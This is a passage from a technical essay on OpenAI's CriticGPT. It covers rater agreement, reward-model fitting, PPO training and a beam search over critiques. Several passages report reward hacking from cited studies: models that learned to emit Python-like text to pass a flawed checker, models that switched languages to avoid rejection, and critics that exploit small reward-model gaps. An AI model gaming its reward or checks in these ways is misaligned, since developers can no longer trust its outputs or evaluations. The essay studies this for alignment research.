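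The remaining disagreement could reflect taste, such as a preference for blunt comments or for suggested fixes, or it could be noise that would change if the same person rated the review again. Separating the two requires repeat ratings from the same people. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which studies how consistent language models are as judges, notes that existing benchmarks lack such data for humans. Taste seems to matter more in some subjects than others. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared research reports, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts.

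### From agreement to accuracy

A simple model gives a rough idea of what an agreement rate implies about accuracy. Assume that one critique in each pair is truly better, and that two raters independently pick it with the same probability $p$. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If raters do better than chance, solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

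| Agreement | Implied accuracy of each rater |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 95% |

By this calculation, the 75% agreement in 2022 means that each rater was right about 85% of the time. Two raters who are each wrong 15% of the time usually make their mistakes on different pairs, so they disagree on about 25% of pairs.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides data to check the arithmetic, though for answers instead of critiques. The researchers constructed outputs of different quality, so they knew which of two should be better. People picked that one 66.9% of the time, from which the formula predicts 55.7% agreement. The measured rate was 55.3%. However, the people in this calculation had judged different outputs of the same quality levels, so they were unlikely to all be misled by the same detail, as raters who read the same critique could be.

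The implied accuracy is also too high if some pairs are harder than others. If half the pairs are so easy that every rater gets them right, and everyone guesses on the other half, raters agree on all the easy pairs and half the hard ones, or 75% overall. Their average accuracy is also 75%, lower than the 85% implied by assuming that all pairs are equally hard. Real comparisons surely vary in difficulty, so the figures in the table are best read as upper limits, even if raters make their mistakes independently.

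Random tie-breaking pushes in the other direction. If a share $t$ of comparisons involves a tie, and raters agree on a share $a$ of the rest, the measured rate is

$$(1-t)\,a + \frac{t}{2}$$

If two raters both think two critiques are equally good but must break the tie by coin toss, they will appear to disagree half the time. Goldberg and colleagues discarded ties, which made up 29% of their pairs for the overall score. Breaking them at random would have reduced an agreement rate of 70% to 64% or less, and the implied accuracy from 82% to 76%, with no change in the raters' judgments. McAleese and colleagues don't report the frequency of ties in their appendix. Some of the low agreement on ordinary answers may have come from raters who saw little difference between the critiques.

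A model trained on human ratings can be more reliable than the individual raters, provided that their mistakes don't all point the same way. In the study of research reports, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers call this figure a practical upper bound for a model trained on the labels, but that seems too low. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on the others. A model that always sided with the majority would match all three experts on the unanimous pairs and two of the three on the rest, so it would agree with a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time.

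### When raters share a mistake

The formula gives the same agreement rate for $p$ and $1-p$, so two raters who are each right only 15% of the time also agree on 75% of pairs. Raters are unlikely to be wrong that often in general, but they could be on one kind of critique, such as those that make an impressive but false claim about an obscure library. Saunders and colleagues had a similar concern about raters who look for flaws in answers, and considered it especially serious if raters miss flaws systematically rather than independently.

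Goldberg and colleagues found two biases of this sort. Authors scored reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even after the researchers matched the reviews for length and for the scores other people gave them. Two co-authors might well agree about which review was better just because it recommended accepting their paper. Evaluators in general also gave higher scores to reviews that the researchers had padded with useless text. Goldberg and colleagues also note that people who give everything the median score out of laziness would be highly consistent.

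A reference description can also raise agreement without making raters better at judging the rest of a critique. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that raters agree on 60% of pairs without a description. With one, they always prefer a critique that mentions the planted error to one that doesn't, which settles 40% of pairs. If they still agree on only 60% of the others, overall agreement rises to 76%, but the raters are no better at recognising fake problems or nitpicks. If the code also has a naturally occurring security hole that is worse than the planted error, two raters who have read the same description may both wrongly prefer the critique that mentions the planted error to the one that found the hole.

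Raters who agree on which critique is better may still have different reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compared two sets of advertising slogans. Both picked the set that a human expert had preferred. The expert had listed four reasons, including that the losing slogans left out the product's name and broke a length limit. o3 gave three of these reasons, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised the winning set's emoji and labels. Two human raters could likewise prefer the same critique, one because it found the bug and the other because it looked thorough. Such a difference could show up in the written rationales that CriticGPT's raters supplied, but not in their overall ratings.

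Mistakes that raters make independently partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model trained on those comparisons learns the mistakes that raters share, along with everything else they prefer.

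## Fitting the reward model to the rankings

The reward model learns from pairs of critiques, so the researchers first turn each set of overall ratings into pairs. Suppose a rater gives critiques A, B, C and D overall ratings of 6, 4, 4 and 2. A beats B, C and D, and B and C each beat D, which puts five of the six possible pairs in order. The sixth pair, B and C, is a tie.

With about 13,000 answers in the CriticGPT data, this gives at most 78,000 pairs. The pairs don't record the size of each difference, so 6 against 2 counts the same as 6 against 4. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues for keeping this information, and its reward models that learned from preference strength made far fewer confident mistakes. Strength is hard to infer from the CriticGPT ratings, though, because they were relative and a rater could spread four nearly equal critiques across the whole scale.

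### The pairwise model and its loss

McAleese and colleagues kept their methods close to ChatGPT's but don't print their loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The usual form is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives critiques A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

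$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater actually chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{other})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and D at 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A 77% of the time. The rater preferred A, so the loss is 0.26; it would have been 1.46 if the rater had preferred D. Training then raises the score of the critique the rater preferred relative to the other, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice (0.23 in the first case, 0.77 in the second). Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, and some of those labels are rater mistakes.

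Pairs from the same set overlap, since each of the four critiques appears in three of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once and averaging the loss. Lambert says averaging also stops prompts with many outputs from dominating the training. That would hardly matter for CriticGPT, because its raters always compared four critiques.

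The formula doesn't account for ties like the one between B and C. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the two scores together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older extensions of Bradley-Terry that assign some probability to a tie. McAleese and colleagues don't say how they handled ties when training the reward model.

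The loss depends only on score differences between critiques of the same answer, because raters never compared critiques of different answers. Adding 5 points to every critique of one answer would therefore leave the loss unchanged. In practice, scores were still somewhat informative across answers. When McAleese and colleagues selected the tasks whose critiques scored highest, those critiques were more likely to have caught a problem and less likely to contain a hallucinated one. The yes-or-no helpfulness labels of 2022 didn't leave the comparison between answers open in this way, because raters judged each critique on its own.

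### Elo scores

McAleese and colleagues report many of their results as Elo scores, on the scale familiar from chess. If two critics have Elo scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the estimated probability that a rater prefers a critique by the first is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The Elo curve is the Bradley-Terry curve with a different base and a stretched scale. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, Elo points. For example, on answers with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. That corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.628/0.372) = 0.52$, or 91 Elo points.

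An Elo score summarises how a critic performed overall with human raters, counting ties as half a win and half a loss, while the reward model scores each critique.

### Scoring without the reference description

Raters could see the reference description for answers with planted errors, but the reward model apparently didn't receive it. The paper doesn't list the reward model's inputs, but this inference is fairly safe because the researchers used the model to score critiques of answers that raters had called "flawless", for which nobody had written an error description. In the 2022 work, Saunders and colleagues stated that the inputs for judging helpfulness were the question, the answer and the critique.

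In the program where a rater had planted `[[]] * n`, some critiques are easier to score than others. If a critique identifies the error, that all the inner lists are the same list, the reward model only has to check a claim about one line of code. If a critique covers only the function's name, the reward model has to detect that something worse is missing, which means finding the error itself. The reward model could predict the ratings more easily by learning the typical features of successful critiques, which perhaps quote a line in the middle of the program and name a specific input that breaks it. A reward model that relied on these features would do well on the training data but would also give high scores to invented errors described in the same style. McAleese and colleagues don't report a test that would show how much their reward model relied on such features.

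Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's preferences but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include the rater's identity and facts that only the rater can see. A reference description is hidden context of the second kind. They prove that, when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others, a rule called the Borda count in voting theory. How much better or worse one option is than another doesn't affect the ranking, except through those chances. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a model flexible enough to fit anything.

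This could matter for hallucinated problems. Suppose that some critiques make a bold claim about an obscure library, that 60% of these claims are true, and that raters can tell which are true but the reward model can't. Suppose also that raters value a true claim at 5, a false one at −8 and a harmless nitpick at 1 (all made-up numbers). The bold claim is worth −0.2 on average, less than the nitpick, but raters prefer it to the nitpick in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. Fitting a model to the values themselves by least squares would put the nitpick first, but would require raters to use the scale consistently from one answer to another. McAleese and colleagues relied on comparisons because raters used the scale inconsistently.

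One remedy is to show the reward model what the raters saw. *Graders should cheat* (2025) found that language models grade answers better with privileged information such as a reference answer, and on one benchmark two of Google's Gemini models outperformed human graders this way. OpenAI could have tried something similar while training the critic, because the training prompts came from the reward model's own dataset, where more than half of the answers had a description. But a reward model that depended on descriptions would be little use on new answers. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a training method meant to avoid this kind of dependence. The model first writes an evaluation without seeing a reference list of criteria, then rescores it with the list in view. Training strengthens the steps that the list supports, and afterwards the model works without the list.

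### The training recipe

McAleese and colleagues started the reward model from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint as the critic. They trained it on a mixture of critique comparisons and ordinary ChatGPT comparisons, and tuned the mixture for performance on held-out critique validation data. The best mixture contained all the critique comparisons and as much ChatGPT data as the compute budget allowed.

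The reward model was probably as large as the critic, since both started from the same checkpoint, although the paper doesn't give sizes. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for policies with 175 billion, because training was less stable with larger reward models. A small reward model may be good enough to recognise a helpful chat reply, but it is at more of a disadvantage when judging whether a much larger critic is right about a bug.

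The paper doesn't explain why the ChatGPT data helped. One possible reason is that the critique dataset was fairly small. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine outputs each, or at least about 200,000 pairs. Repeating a small dataset doesn't make up for its size, since Ouyang and colleagues found that more than one pass quickly led to overfitting. Chat comparisons also contain a lot of information about which code works and which explanations are clear. They reflect chat raters' preferences too, including any preference for a confident tone, though the reward model can at least use the prompt to distinguish critiques from chat responses.

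The critique comparisons added something that the chat data lacked. McAleese and colleagues trained another reward model and policy on a subset of ChatGPT's data, with a similar amount of training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this model on naturally occurring errors.

### What noisy ratings do to the scores

If raters pick the better critique with probability $p$, the loss is smallest when the reward model also predicts $p$. The score gap that it learns is then

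$$r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table applies this to the accuracy that each agreement rate implies, assuming for simplicity that all pairs are equally hard. The gaps are calculated from unrounded accuracies.

| Agreement between raters | Implied accuracy of each rater | Score gap the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.96 |
| 70% | 82% | 1.49 |
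| 75% | 85% | 1.76 |
| 90% | 95% | 2.89 |

So even when one critique is clearly better, a perfectly fitted reward model will score it only 0.96 points higher if raters are right 72% of the time, compared with 1.76 points if they are right 85% of the time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) equivalently describes noisy raters as people who act as though every difference in quality were smaller than it is. If the differences were halved, raters who label a pair correctly 90% of the time would label it correctly only 75% of the time.

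Noise would do little harm if it shrank every gap by the same factor, because developers can multiply the rewards to compensate. But raters can be unsure about some qualities and consistent about others. Suppose raters prefer the tidier of two critiques 72% of the time, all else being equal, and can judge tidiness equally well with or without a reference description. With a description, they also prefer the critique that found the error 85% of the time, so finding the error is worth 1.76 points and tidiness 0.96. An untidy critique that found the error then scores higher than a tidy one that missed it. If the 85% falls to 72% without a description, both qualities are worth 0.96 and the two critiques get the same score. Optimisation can make this worse, because a critic trained hard against the reward model will exploit even small differences in score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*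 (2026) makes this point about reward models in general.

Noise also makes data less informative. When raters are right 72% of the time rather than 85%, it takes roughly four times as many comparisons to put the majority the same number of standard errors above 50%, and so establish which critique they prefer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward models on 300,000 simulated comparisons in which noise had flipped 33.6% of the labels. The results followed the same overall trend as without noise, but the fit was a bit looser, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend shows clearly. That is fairly encouraging for anyone with plenty of data, but the flips in this experiment were random, unlike mistakes that raters share.

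Ordinary preference data may be no cleaner. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), an automatic tool flagged as possibly mislabelled 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Many of these pairs may be close calls rather than mistakes.

### The run without planted errors

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics using only comparisons of critiques of unmodified answers. These critics did much worse than CriticGPT on both planted and naturally occurring errors. The result on natural errors is more surprising, because unmodified answers contain only natural errors and so might seem to provide better training for finding them.

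The researchers had GPT-4 evaluate these critics in place of human raters, answering the same questions about each critique. The difference was severe enough that they did not go on to present human evaluations. They give no figures for the difference, and they limit the finding to their own compute budget.

The researchers suspect that the lower agreement between raters, who had no reference description for these answers, produced a worse reward model and so a worse critic. The arithmetic above shows how this could happen. But leaving out the planted errors also removed all the human-written critiques and, unless the researchers collected extra comparisons to compensate, more than half of the answers in the dataset. A larger share of the remaining answers had no serious flaw, and a reward model learns little from such answers about how highly to score a serious finding. Any of these changes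 could have hurt the critic even if raters had agreed perfectly.

A better test of whether noise is the cause would keep the planted errors and randomly flip some of the preferences until agreement fell to the level for unmodified answers. If the critic then did just as badly, noise alone could explain the result.

### One overall score or a weighted sum

Raters scored each critique on several questions, so OpenAI could have calculated the reward from those answers, for example by adding points for catching the known error and subtracting points for a fake problem. A developer could then see why a critique scored badly, and could change how much each answer counted without asking raters to score the critiques again.

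The weights are hard to choose. Suppose a critique earns 4 points for catching the known error, 3 for having no fake problems, 2 for having no nitpicks and 1 for being concise. A concise critique that catches the error but also contains a nitpick and a false claim gets 5 points, while one that reads "No problems found" gets 6. Raising the first weight would fix this case, but the right weight depends on how serious the error is, and the form had no question about that.

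*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies a general weakness of weighted sums. A model can make up for failing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones, and reinforcement learning will push it to do so. With an overall rating, the rater can decide that one failure outweighs everything else.

Most of the experimental evidence on this choice comes from training models to answer questions, with a language model as judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the results with fixed weights, such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In another, the judge read all the criteria and gave one score from 1 to 10, much as CriticGPT's raters answered the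 specific questions before giving an overall rating. The single score worked best overall. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights gave more control but could be brittle.

The difference can be much larger after adjusting for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, compares the same two methods after 200 steps of training. On a benchmark of difficult health conversations, the weighted sum scored higher, at 56.2 against 50.5. But its answers had grown to about twice the length, and after an adjustment for length it scored 3.8 against 31.9. The likely reason is that a weighted sum rises with every additional criterion an answer meets, whereas a single score from a judge stops rising at some point. A critic has the same incentive to write more, since each extra comment is another chance to mention the known error. The CriticGPT form would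 have limited this to some extent, because it also included questions about nitpicks, fake problems and wordiness.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that the method of combining scores made little difference. With the criteria and the judgements on each held fixed, neither weighting the criteria nor arranging them in a hierarchy gave consistent improvements. But the study looked at how well the scores evaluate existing answers. Two formulas that agree on nearly all of the answers models write today can still disagree on the answers a model learns to write when it trains against one of them.

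An overall score also has a drawback. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that a single verdict on $K$ equally weighted criteria carries only about $1/K^2$ as much information about each criterion as a separate verdict on it would. If CriticGPT's raters weighted the four qualities they were told to favour equally, an overall preference would carry about a sixteenth as much information about accuracy as a direct comparison of accuracy. But the direct questions are more useful only if raters can answer them consistently, and CriticGPT's raters did so mainly for the question about the known error. A reward based on that question alone would not have covered false claims or any error that nobody had planted.

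## Training the critic and searching for high-scoring critiques

Once the reward model was trained, McAleese and colleagues could use it to score any critique without asking a rater. They used the scores to train the critic, making it more likely to write critiques that raters would prefer. When the trained critic reviewed an answer, they used the scores again in a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and kept one.

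### The reinforcement learning step

McAleese and colleagues trained the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF at the time. The critic wrote critiques, the reward model scored them, and PPO used the scores to update the critic.

PPO compares each critique's score with the prediction of a value function, which learns what score the critic is likely to get on a given answer. If the value function predicts 1.0, PPO makes the words of a critique more likely when it scores 1.5 and less likely when it scores 0.6. Training the reward model on comparisons can leave the scores for one answer's critiques arbitrarily higher than another's, but this does little harm in PPO because the value function learns to predict the difference.

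PPO also limits how much the critic changes in one update. It gives no credit for moving a word's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. That doesn't stop the critic from changing a great deal over many updates, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The critic then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y, c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

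Here $r(x, y, c)$ is the reward for critique $c$ of answer $y$ to question $x$, and the objective averages it over the critiques that the critic $\pi$ writes. The KL divergence measures how far the critic's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is useful because a reward model is most reliable on critiques like the ones that raters compared. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar objective to train critics of mathematical answers. McAleese and colleagues don't describe their penalty, but they kept their methods close to ChatGPT's.

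If training found the exact optimum, each critique's probability would be its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Disagreement between raters weakens training by shrinking the differences in reward. In the simple model of the previous section, 75% agreement lets the reward model learn a gap of 1.76 points between a better critique and a worse one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training then multiplies the odds of the better critique over the worse one by 34. At 60% agreement, the gap is 0.96 points and the factor is only 7. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.27 would restore the factor of 34, but would also amplify the reward for tidiness.

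For PPO, McAleese and colleagues used only prompts that requested critiques, all from the reward model's dataset. The critic was therefore trained on answers whose critiques raters had already compared, where the reward model's scores were probably most accurate. The team also fine-tuned CriticGPT with less compute than was used for ChatGPT.

### A more cautious critic

Reinforcement learning made the critic more conservative. Without the search, CriticGPT had much higher precision than the production version of ChatGPT but lower recall. On code with naturally occurring errors, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

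The rating instructions probably explain part of this, since they told raters to favour accurate and concise critiques and to mark down nitpicks. Suppose that adding a correct comment raises a critique's reward by 0.6 and adding a false one lowers it by 1.0 (made-up numbers). If a comment has probability $p$ of being correct, adding it changes the expected reward by

$$0.6p - 1.0(1-p) = 1.6p - 1$$

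which is positive only if $p$ is above 62.5%. A critic trained on this reward learns to leave out comments that are more likely right than wrong but not by enough.

McAleese and colleagues also blame the difference in compute, because the production version of ChatGPT had far more training than their research models. Their comparison with a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar length of time supports this. They favored that version by choosing the checkpoint that caught the most planted errors in validation data, but CriticGPT still had higher precision and recall, even without the search.

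CriticGPT therefore had better coverage of naturally occurring errors than this version of ChatGPT, but may have had worse coverage than the production version. The production version differed mainly in using more data and compute, so more of both seems to improve coverage even when little of the data concerns critiques.

McAleese and colleagues estimated that a larger model without critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. CriticGPT was already a GPT-4-family model, so the estimate extrapolates a trend far beyond any model they could test, and the true figure might be 10 or 100 times. The estimate also leaves out the months raters spent comparing critiques.

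A different reward can make a critic too aggressive instead. Xi and colleagues trained critics on school mathematics problems using the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. A second model, which they kept fixed, wrote an answer, read the critique and revised the answer. They tried three rewards:

- **Final correctness.** The critic earned 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 otherwise.
- **Improvement.** The critic earned the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original.
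- **Weighted correction.** The critic earned 1 if a wrong answer became right, 0.2 if a right answer stayed right, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong.

Critics trained with the reward for final correctness or the reward for improvement protected right answers but got too few wrong ones corrected. The similar effects make sense because the two rewards differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critic can't change. Critics trained with the weighted reward got more wrong answers corrected but didn't learn to leave right answers alone.

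A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose any criticism makes the fixed model change its answer, which corrects a wrong answer but makes a right one wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that the original answer is wrong. Under final correctness, the expected reward is $q$ for criticising and $1-q$ for approving, so criticising is better only if $q$ is above 50%. Under the weighted reward, the expected reward for approving falls to $0.2(1-q)$, so criticising is better once $q$ is above about 17%. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic directly for correctly judging whether an answer was right, which improved its judgement of both right and wrong answers.

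Their rewards came from checking answers automatically, while CriticGPT's came from raters. Both kinds of reward imply a level of confidence above which speaking up increases the expected reward, whether or not the developers chose that level deliberately.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

To make CriticGPT less conservative, McAleese and colleagues added a search called Force Sampling Beam Search rather than retraining the model with a different reward. The search makes the critic continue after it would normally have stopped, whereas the best-of-N method that Saunders and colleagues used in 2022 only chooses among critiques of the length the critic writes anyway.

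The search relies on the critique format, in which a fixed marker opens each quoted passage and a comment follows. It works like this:

1. Start a critique with the marker, so that the critic has to quote part of the answer and comment on it. Sample four continuations. Each is a complete critique and may contain several comments.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
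3. Reopen each of the two by removing the end-of-text signal, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quoted passage. Add the marker again to force another comment, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Repeat the scoring and continuing until there have been four rounds of sampling.
5. Rank the critiques from all four rounds by their reward plus a bonus for each quoted passage, and output the best.

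The first round produces 4 critiques and each later round produces 8, for a total of 28. In general, with $n$ continuations, $k$ critiques kept and $d$ rounds, the number is

$$n\,[k(d-1) + 1]$$

If the search extended the critique of the "/safedir" program, it would delete the general closing sentence and force the critic to quote another part of the code. The new comment might describe a real problem that the critic would otherwise have left out. But the critic has to comment on something even if nothing else is wrong, so the reward model has to distinguish real problems from nitpicks and invented ones.

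The search never removes an earlier comment. If a critique contains a false claim after the first round, all its continuations contain the claim too, so the search can remove it only by dropping the whole critique.

The score in the final step is

$$\text{reward} + m \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where $m$ is the length modifier. Suppose that the best candidates have 2, 4 and 6 comments, each attached to one quoted passage, and rewards of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4. The table shows their scores for three values of $m$, with the winner in bold.

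| Candidate | Reward | Score with $m = 0$ | Score with $m = 0.2$ | Score with $m = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 comments | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 comments | 1.2 | 1.2 | **2.0** | 3.2 |
| 6 comments | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | **3.4** |

The modifier $m$ is the amount of reward the developer will give up for one more comment. Going from 2 comments to 4 lowers the reward by 0.3 points, or 0.15 per comment, so the longer critique scores higher overall once $m$ is above 0.15. Going from 4 to 6 lowers it by 0.4 per comment. Because the modifier is used only in the final step, a developer can run the search once and then compare several values of $m$ on the same 28 critiques.

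A high modifier overrides the raters' preferences. The 2-comment critique scores 1.1 points higher than the 6-comment one, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model predicts that raters would prefer it 75% of the time. With $m$ at 0.5, the search still outputs the 6-comment critique. This can be reasonable if the developer cares more about missed errors than the raters did when they gave their overall ratings.

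CriticGPT's reward model had learned from raters who disliked long-windedness, so its developers had to add a bonus for length. *Sphinx* (2026) describes the opposite correction in a model for reviewing proposed code changes. The model was trained with a reward based on how many checklist items its comments cover. Longer reviews tend to cover more items, so the researchers reduced the reward for reviews that were too long compared with a reference.

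### What the search changed

McAleese and colleagues tried four length modifiers. They chose the values so that the winning critiques matched the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths that came up during the search. They also ran the search with the production version of ChatGPT writing the critiques and the critique reward model scoring them. The average number of quoted passages was:

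| Critic | 10th percentile | 25th | 50th | 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Unless they state otherwise, McAleese and colleagues use the name CriticGPT for the trained critic with the search at the 50th percentile.

OpenAI then plotted how comprehensive each critic was on naturally occurring errors against how well it avoided hallucinated problems and nitpicks. The settings for CriticGPT form a curve, from short critiques with few spurious claims to longer ones that cover more but contain more mistakes. The search restored the coverage that the trained critic had lost, and OpenAI presented it as a way to adjust how aggressively the critic looks for problems.

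This is only loosely a precision-recall curve, because both axes show how often raters scored one critic above another. The plot ranks the critics but doesn't measure what share of their claims were true or what share of the errors they found. It is still the right kind of comparison, because a critic can look better on one axis just by writing more or less, and the curve shows whether another critic does better at the same level of coverage.

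ChatGPT with the search also became more comprehensive, but it never reached the high precision that CriticGPT could. The search can only select from what the critic writes. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each comment has a 20% chance of being spurious for ChatGPT and a 10% chance for CriticGPT, independently of the others. A critique with four comments would then have no spurious claims 41% of the time for ChatGPT and 66% for CriticGPT. Even at its shortest setting, ChatGPT averaged four quoted passages, as many as CriticGPT's default, so it also had less room to gain precision by shortening its critiques.

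The result suggests that most of the gain in precision came from training the critic, not from filtering its output. Training and search used the same reward model, so they may share a weakness. If that model scores some kind of false claim too highly, training makes the critic more likely to write such claims and the search more likely to select them.

### Missed errors and invented ones

Neither the reward nor the search determines which point on the curve is best. Setting $m$ to 0 selects the critique that the reward model scores highest, but those scores reflect which critiques raters preferred. A developer who wants to use critics to improve another model's training also needs to know how missed and invented problems affect that model.

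The formula that Trębacz and colleagues gave for the value of reporting a finding shows how much the answer can vary. By that formula, a comment is worth making if its chance of being correct is above

$$\frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

If checking takes 5 minutes ($V$), a false alarm does 10 minutes' worth of damage ($F$) and a correct finding saves an hour ($S$), the critic should report any finding with more than a 21% chance of being correct. If a correct finding saves only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. A critic trained on the made-up reward from earlier, whose threshold is 62.5%, would report far too few findings in the first case and slightly too many in the second. Trębacz and colleagues likewise accept more false alarms from automated checks during training than from the reviewer that developers use.

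McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the question for RLHF. For each of several points on the curve, a separate set of graders would compare ChatGPT answers with the help of critiques from that setting. Researchers would then train a model on each set of comparisons and see which model wrote the best code. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive because each point needs its own round of human data collection.

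Some cheaper experiments vary the errors in an automatic checker instead. They concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often with unit tests as the checker. A checker that accepts a wrong answer is like a grader whose critic missed an error, and a checker that rejects a right answer is like a grader whose critic invented one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a checker's quality as

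$$J = 1 - (\text{share of right answers rejected}) - (\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

Their mathematical model predicts that random errors only slow learning when $J$ is above 0, but that training makes the model worse when $J$ is below 0. The two kinds of error count equally in $J$, though in practice one may be more harmful than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in experiments by Rad and colleagues with $J$ at 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejected right answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones. With an error-free checker, it scored 20.8.

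*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) comes closer to the ideal experiment, with a separate training run for each of 25 combinations of the two error rates. When the checker rejected 50% of right answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones, the model's best score on the unit tests was 0.896. With the rates swapped, it was 0.878. Across the ten such pairs, the setting that accepted more wrong answers scored lower in six, higher in three, and the same in one. Most of the differences were small, the runs used a single random seed, and the researchers conclude that the results don't establish a general preference for precision or recall.

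These errors were random, but a critic's errors usually follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and gave the checker systematic errors. One checker rejected correct answers that used a particular format. The models learned to avoid the format, and training took longer but ended at a similar accuracy. Another checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the models had little left to learn from, and their true accuracy levelled off well below that of models trained with a perfect checker. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

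The checker that accepted near misses resembles a critic that reliably overlooks subtle bugs. A model can learn to produce whatever errors the critic overlooks, which is some reason to prefer a less conservative critic when its critiques will guide training. The analogy is only a loose one, because checkers deliver their verdict directly, while graders can dismiss a critic's false complaint or notice an error it missed. RLHF also uses comparisons between answers instead of separate verdicts on each.

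Invented problems can also teach a model bad habits if they follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi mention that models learned to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected correct answers in English. If a critic always flagged functions for not validating their inputs, and graders accepted this criticism, the answering model would learn to add unnecessary checks.

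## What the signal rewards besides catching planted errors

McAleese and colleagues told raters to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks, but raters may also have rewarded qualities that nobody asked for. A critique can earn a higher overall rating because it:

- finds the planted error
- finds other real errors
- leaves out false or petty claims
- is short
- is clearly written
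- seems right, whether or not it is

The reward model learns whatever mixture of these the raters applied.

### Ranking critiques that catch the same error

In the paper's diagram, a rater planted `[[]] * n` in a program written by ChatGPT. The program also has a function called `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. That drops the last item of a list instead of reversing it. This may only be a slip in the diagram, but to a rater it would look much like a naturally occurring error, because nobody planted it and the reference description doesn't mention it. The table compares four invented critiques of this code.

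| Critique | Reward for catching the planted error | Possible overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| A: all the inner lists are the same list | 1 | 5 |
| B: the same point, and `reverse_list` doesn't reverse | 1 | 7 |
| C: the same point, a complaint about the function's name, and a false claim that the function crashes when n is 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D: only the complaint about the name | 0 | 1 |

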